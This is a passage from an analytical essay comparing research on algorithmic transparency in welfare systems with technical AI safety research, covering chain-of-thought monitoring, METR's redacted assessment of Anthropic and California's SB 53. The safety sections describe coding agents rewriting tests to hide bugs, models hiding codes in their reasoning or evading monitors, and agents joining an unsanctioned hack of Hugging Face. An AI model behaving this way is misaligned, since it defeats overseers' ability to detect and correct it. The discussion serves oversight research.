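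Das and colleagues show convincingly that the published documents did not answer these applicants' questions. They establish less about the software, because officers make every refusal and the researchers could not tell which delays the software had caused. Even the complete decision tree might not have shown whether 1,500 dollars was enough. Reddit users may also differ from other applicants, and the researchers could not recover deleted posts. A useful disclosure would have to cover officers' standards as well as the model, although publishing an exact threshold would tempt some applicants to borrow money for a week to meet it.

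### Mapping a system from its register entry

de Troya and colleagues tested whether professionals could make better use of a disclosure by working through it together. They chose an entry from a Dutch city's register for Avola, a tool that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. Eight people took part in the study, and six of them joined the mapping workshops: two city employees, two from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. The researchers gave them a draft map of Avola and the organisations around it, based mainly on the entry, and asked what was missing.

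The civil society participants added places to complain that were missing from the entry, such as the data protection authority and the courts. They also asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments, and whether these covered the current version of the software. City staff added the politicians who approve such systems. The ombudsman's staff added the least. They were more interested in what happens to a citizen than in how a system works, and one thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

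The researchers then used the maps to work out how Avola could harm someone, with a method that engineers use to prevent accidents in fields such as aviation. In one scenario, which closely resembles the case of the old address file, Avola gives bad advice because a government record is out of date, and a caseworker accepts it because she thinks software that applies the law can't be biased. The claimant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody compares complaints, the city never notices that the same thing has happened to others.

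According to the entry, the city had assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights. The city let the researchers read the assessment, which an outsider would have had to request. In answer to its question about errors, officials had written that these were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An outsider who obtained the assessment would therefore have found no error rate in it.

The workshops suggest that an entry with little detail can help experts ask good questions. They are weaker evidence that it helps anyone get answers, because the answers came from city staff and internal documents. The researchers did not find any claimants whom Avola had harmed, and they had no comparison group working without the entry. Few welfare advisers could spare three hours for each system they encounter.

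### What kind of information mattered

The four main cases differ in which information had an effect and who acted on it:

| Case | Information that mattered most | Who forced or made the change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits | Parents' experiences, then internal records | Parliament | Years |
| Robodebt | A legal challenge to a method that was already public | A claimant in the Federal Court | About three years after heavy criticism began |
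| School grades | Pupils' own results | The government, after protests | Days |
| Smart Check | Results of the city's own pilot | The city official in charge | Months, before full use |

Seeing the results was enough to bring about correction when people had something to compare them with. Pupils in England knew what grades their teachers had expected, received their results at the same time and had university places at stake. People who received Robodebt letters in Australia could also see the result, but many had to find old payslips to show that it was wrong, and each dealt with the agency alone. These differences may explain why a few days of protest achieved more in England than three years of criticism did in Australia. This explanation is only plausible, because the cases differ in many other ways, including how much political influence the two groups had.

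Technical detail was necessary to discover bias, both in Amsterdam and in the childcare benefits model, because each applicant saw only her own result.

In every case Johnson and colleagues studied in which a court or regulator stopped an algorithm under existing law, the process took much longer than when the owner chose to stop, and it often lasted several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. Oregon's human services department, by contrast, dropped a tool for screening reports of child abuse two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it.

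Publicity leads to quick correction if the people in charge care about it. The Australian government resisted it for years until a court forced a change. In the Netherlands, a court also had to order the government to stop using SyRI, a system for detecting benefits fraud, because it violated the right to privacy.

Most organisations that stopped using an algorithm left its past decisions in place, so earlier mistakes went uncorrected. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care its algorithm had cut, while hundreds of others in the same position got nothing. The correction for the English pupils was unusual because it reached everyone.

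### Whether political pressure did the work

The dates partly support the possibility that political pressure ended these systems and transparency only followed. The royal commission published Robodebt's internal history more than three years after the scheme ended, the Dutch inquiry reported after the tax authority had stopped using its model, and journalists published their analysis of Smart Check in 2025. In all three cases, the most detailed disclosures helped establish what had gone wrong but came too late to stop the system.

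Redden and colleagues found political intervention in only eight of their 61 cases, but this count probably understates its importance because politicians often act through the other factors. For example, after the story about Oregon's tool, a US senator immediately contacted the department with questions about racial bias, so press coverage and political pressure both contributed.

Pressure also depends on information. English pupils, for example, protested after they saw their grades. Pressure alone did not stop Robodebt, which continued until a claimant took the government to court.

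Smart Check is a better test because the opposition came before the results. The Participation Council demanded an end to the project in 2022, but the city continued. The city stopped it in 2023, after the pilot had shown new bias and no clear improvement over caseworkers. Groot Wassink said he would have found such a biased model very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. He was clearly worried about the political reaction, but that worry came from the pilot's results.

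Rotterdam is a useful comparison with Amsterdam because it had the same national laws and the same recent scandal. It used a model to select people on welfare for fraud checks, and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model singled out vulnerable groups. It suspended the model only after outside scrutiny. Amsterdam looked for bias, recorded what it found and stopped at the pilot stage. Two cities can't settle whether disclosure leads to correction, but their political climates were similar and the main difference was how much each had found out about its own model.

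## How this research differs from technical AI safety research

Amsterdam tested Smart Check partly because it expected to have to defend the model in public. A company that builds AI models may run similar tests as part of technical AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Researchers in that field also talk about transparency, but they usually mean that experts can see how a model arrives at its outputs.

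The table compares the two fields, using as examples the benefits office and a company that has built a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software with little supervision).

| | Research on algorithmic transparency | Technical AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An institution and its system: the office and its fraud score | A model: the one behind the coding agent |
| Question | Is power answerable? Can a claimant make the office justify her score? | Does the model behave as intended? Does the agent fix the bug, or rewrite the test so that the bug goes unnoticed? |
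| Audience | The public and forums, such as a tribunal | Developers and evaluators, such as the team that decides on release |
| Methods | Legal analysis, studies of registers, records requests, experiments on readers | Tests of behaviour, analysis of the model's internal computations, monitoring of its written reasoning |
| Measure of success | The office corrects wrong decisions | The agent rarely cheats, and monitors catch it when it does |
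| Failure feared | An office harms people who cannot challenge it, as in the childcare benefits affair | A model pursues something its developers did not want and conceals it |

Most of these differences arise because the two fields study different things. Safety researchers study models, and a model, unlike an office, cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense. They therefore ask how the model behaves and leave the question of who should answer for it to others.

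The two kinds of research overlap somewhat. ProPublica tested the outputs of COMPAS much as a safety evaluator might. Some researchers also want the study of AI to shift towards institutions. Wan and colleagues complain that measurement in AI concentrates on the technology's capabilities and risks, even though companies' decisions shape the technology.

### Looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers and puts them through many layers of arithmetic. Anyone with the model's files can read every number, but a single number rarely means anything by itself. Creel's expert had this problem with a small network, where she could trace every unit but not state the rule the network followed.

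Researchers therefore look for patterns across many numbers that correspond to something people can name. Suppose they want to know whether the coding agent distinguishes tests from real work. They give it 1,000 of each and find a pattern that appears in 90 percent of the tests and 5 percent of the real tasks. The pattern might represent the idea of a test, or only the tidy formatting the tests share. To find out which, they can tidy the formatting of some real tasks and see whether the pattern appears. They can also suppress the pattern while the agent works. If the agent then cheats more often on tests, the pattern probably affects its behaviour.

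Experts can use this work to learn about causes that nobody could infer from the outputs alone. But it covers only the patterns that researchers have found. If they suppress a pattern and nothing changes, the model may represent the same thing in another way that they missed.

Such a pattern would also be hard to use as an alarm if deception is rare. Suppose the pattern appears in 90 percent of deceptive answers and only 1 percent of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, the alarm would flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The benefits office would have the same problem if fraud were that rare.

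In 2026, researchers still depend heavily on reading what a model writes to learn what it is doing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that this monitoring would collapse if models stopped reasoning in text, and they do not assume that another method could replace it.

### Reading the reasoning a model writes

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another model, can read the steps and raise an alarm. Suppose a coding agent edits a test file. Someone who saw only the edit could not tell whether it was a sensible repair. If the agent had first written that it would make the test pass without fixing the bug, that would be a good reason for the monitor to stop it.

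The method works only if the written reasoning matches the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which it may not, each of which needs a different test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification. Researchers can add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words do not reflect it. Researchers can alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse as expected.
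- The wording carries a hidden code. Researchers can paraphrase the reasoning and check whether the model does worse without its original words.

Zerilli and colleagues pointed out that human officials also write justifications after the fact. One difference is that researchers can rerun a model's decision with one sentence of its reasoning removed, which they can't do with a caseworker's.

Several signs suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. The model was also considerably better than earlier ones at controlling what its reasoning contained. A model would probably need that ability to hide something deliberately, though having it does not prove that the model hides anything.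 Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less in its more powerful models.

If developers penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, they may accidentally teach the model to cheat without mentioning it.

A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning can be read. Davies and Bearman discuss a proposal that developers report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. If a problem takes 60 steps that must happen in order, a model that can do at most 20 steps without writing anything down has to write at least twice along the way. A model that can do all 60 doesn't have to write down any intermediate steps, so a monitor that reads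 its text may learn nothing about how it solved the problem.

### One kind of transparency without the other

Expert understanding of a model does not help the public if the operator keeps the model secret. If a benefits office assessed claims using a secret one-page table of points, claimants could not object to the table, even though it would be so simple that a safety researcher would find little in it to study.

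A model can also behave exactly as its operators intend and still treat people unjustly. Robodebt's simple calculation did what the government had built it to do. The fault lay in what the government intended, so making the software follow instructions more reliably would not have protected the people who received debt notices.

A city could also document its welfare software thoroughly and offer a clear way to appeal, even if nobody understood the neural network behind it. If the network got 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong, a good appeals process could correct most of them. Many scholars of accountability could accept this arrangement.

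A safety researcher would be less comfortable relying on a network's past error rate, because it may not predict what the network does in a new situation. For welfare decisions, the city could probably notice a rise in errors and respond. But if an agent with access to a power grid makes one catastrophic mistake, an appeals process is useless. I think this explains the fields' different priorities better than any disagreement about the value of openness.

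Both kinds of transparency are of little use unless someone checks what is disclosed, whether that is a register entry or an AI agent's written reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took part in an unsanctioned hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught them, but the system was not running at the time.

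### What developers could disclose about written reasoning

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish figures on whether their models' written reasoning remains informative. Whether it does is a technical question, but their proposal is about what companies tell outsiders. Their paper first circulated in July 2026, and the later version covers developments up to October.

They began with 21 candidate disclosures and scored each from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: how informative it is, whether a tested way to measure it exists, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily developers could collect it, and how likely developers are to agree. They then chose at least one for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. They also checked what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already disclose:

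| Proposed disclosure | Question it helps to answer | Current disclosure by the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and to details of the model's architecture | Does the model still need to write its reasoning down? | Partial |
| Naturalness | Can people read the reasoning? | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Does it match the model's computation? | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour does the monitor miss? | Partial |
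| Uplift | How much does access to the reasoning help the monitor? | Full |

All three companies got the same mark in every row. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five items is feasible, because at least one company has reported each item. This conclusion is a little generous, since they found only partial reports for four of the five, such as results from a single method or summaries instead of raw reasoning.

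The scores are fairly rough. Naturalness scored 18 out of 25, the same as a measure of how much reasoning the model writes, and uplift tied at 16 with a measure of computing power. Davies and Bearman broke the ties in favour of the more direct measure. They defined only the scores of 1 and 5. One author did the scoring, another reviewed it, and about ten outside researchers commented on the leading candidates. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that close rankings are only indicative. By contrast, the Stanford index had two people score every item separately.

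An invented example shows why they recommend several figures instead of one. Suppose that models attempt 100 harmful actions in each of three tests:

| | Caught from actions alone | Caught with reasoning as well | Uplift | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60 | 85 | 25 | 15 |
| New model with less informative reasoning | 60 | 65 | 5 | 35 |
| New model with better checks on its actions | 80 | 85 | 5 | 15 |

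Uplift falls from 25 to 5 for both new models. This is a problem for the model with less informative reasoning, because its monitor now misses 35 harmful actions. For the other model, the fall only means that the monitor needs the reasoning less.

Davies and Bearman leave companies free to choose their own tests, partly so that nobody can train a model to do well on a known test. They also regret that different tests make companies hard to compare. Solving both problems at once would be difficult, but a common test that an outside evaluator keeps secret and replaces often might be a reasonable compromise.

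They would show raw reasoning only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company. Competitors could use the text to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The public would see the scores and have to trust those outsiders to check them.

OpenAI disclosed the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and attracted a good deal of criticism, including questions from a US senator, but released the model anyway. The disclosure made this criticism possible, although Davies and Bearman accept that bad publicity alone may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning.

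### California's law on frontier developers

California now requires some disclosures about AI safety by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

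The law requires different disclosures for different audiences. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers must publicly explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they govern their own use of their models. They must also publish reports on what a model can do, the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations. The state receives summaries of companies' internal assessments. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill adds that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and that employees who report safety violations get stronger protection.

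GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind the law. Legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, but if they wait for evidence, serious harm may come first. The law is meant to produce that evidence in the meantime. It lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check what companies claim about them.

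Critics doubt that the law requires enough. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, which lost provisions on safety and liability. Penalties are capped at $1 million. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the law protects trade secrets, so a company might be able to withhold the details outsiders would need to check its summary.

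The law only partly addresses both fields' concerns. It makes institutions accountable for their models, but it deals with catastrophe, so a claimant with a wrong fraud score would learn nothing from it about her case. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

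Outside evaluators can see more than any of these laws makes public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, internal data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, forecasts about a future model, and interviews with staff.

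METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

Anthropic let METR publish METR's main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, which most algorithm registers don't show.

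The company's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could hasten the danger the report describes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that malicious actors could misuse some safety information. The company therefore prefers to give evaluators deep access and have them publish their conclusions. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have been released without them.

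The case for publishing more comes partly from within METR. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay published before the assessment, gives three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry need evidence to take part in the debate, and they gain less from faster development than company employees do. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

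Cotra wants companies to learn from each other's documents, but Anthropic fears that this would help its competitors. Both can be right, depending on the document. A description of how a company monitors its agents would help competitors make theirs safer, while a record of which training methods gave the largest gains would speed up their development. The hard cases are facts that would do both. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary, so the dispute is mostly about how many there should be and whether the company should decide, as it does now.

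The amount of redaction is a poor measure of openness by itself. In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) without redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR later had far more to redact because it had seen far more. It also disagreed with the company in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

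On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report. She conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliament.

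Byrne has the better argument. Lazar made a similar one about armies, and the EU's highest court took a similar view of credit-scoring firms' trade secrets. Every additional copy does increase the risk of a leak, as Anthropic could reply, but the committee could reduce that risk by reading the report on the company's premises. In Bovens's terms, a forum has questioned an actor, and it cannot judge the answer without the evidence.

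### Whether the two fields should merge

The two papers that deal most directly with disclosure by AI companies suggest that transparency research draws on safety research more than safety research draws on it. Wan and colleagues list safety research among the sources for their index's original questions, and the index covers risks and how companies reduce them. The main text of Davies and Bearman's paper has 85 footnotes, which cite AI companies, evaluators, machine-learning papers, and some policy work and journalism. None cites the Stanford index or research on algorithm registers. Two papers are far too few to describe two fields, and counts of citations and shared authors across thousands of papers would be much better evidence.

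There is a good case for closer ties between the two fields, since both need information from the same few companies and have to decide whether to believe it. Davies and Bearman could have learned from the Stanford index how much scores change when companies write their own reports, or when the questions change between editions. Scholars of accountability may struggle to judge a company's claim that it can monitor its models unless someone explains why the models' written reasoning can mislead. Evaluators have also begun to study institutions. METR's assessment was largely about how a company does research, and its terms of access raise the same questions as the contracts of New York's hiring auditors.

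Merging the two fields completely could still leave both worse off. They have different skills and standards of success, and someone who can find a pattern in a neural network may know nothing about what a tribunal can order. If they shared a budget and priorities, people worried about catastrophe might regard a wrong benefits decision as trivial, and people who study welfare offices might dismiss a danger that has not yet happened. A combined measure could also mislead, as xAI's very different scores on the AI Transparency Atlas and the Stanford index suggest.

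Working together on particular problems seems more promising than merging the two fields. For example, the Stanford team could add questions about uplift, and a safety researcher could tell the team which answers are too vague to be useful. If the Commons committee gets METR's evidence, it will need someone who can assess a forecast of a model's training and someone who knows what a parliament can make a company do.
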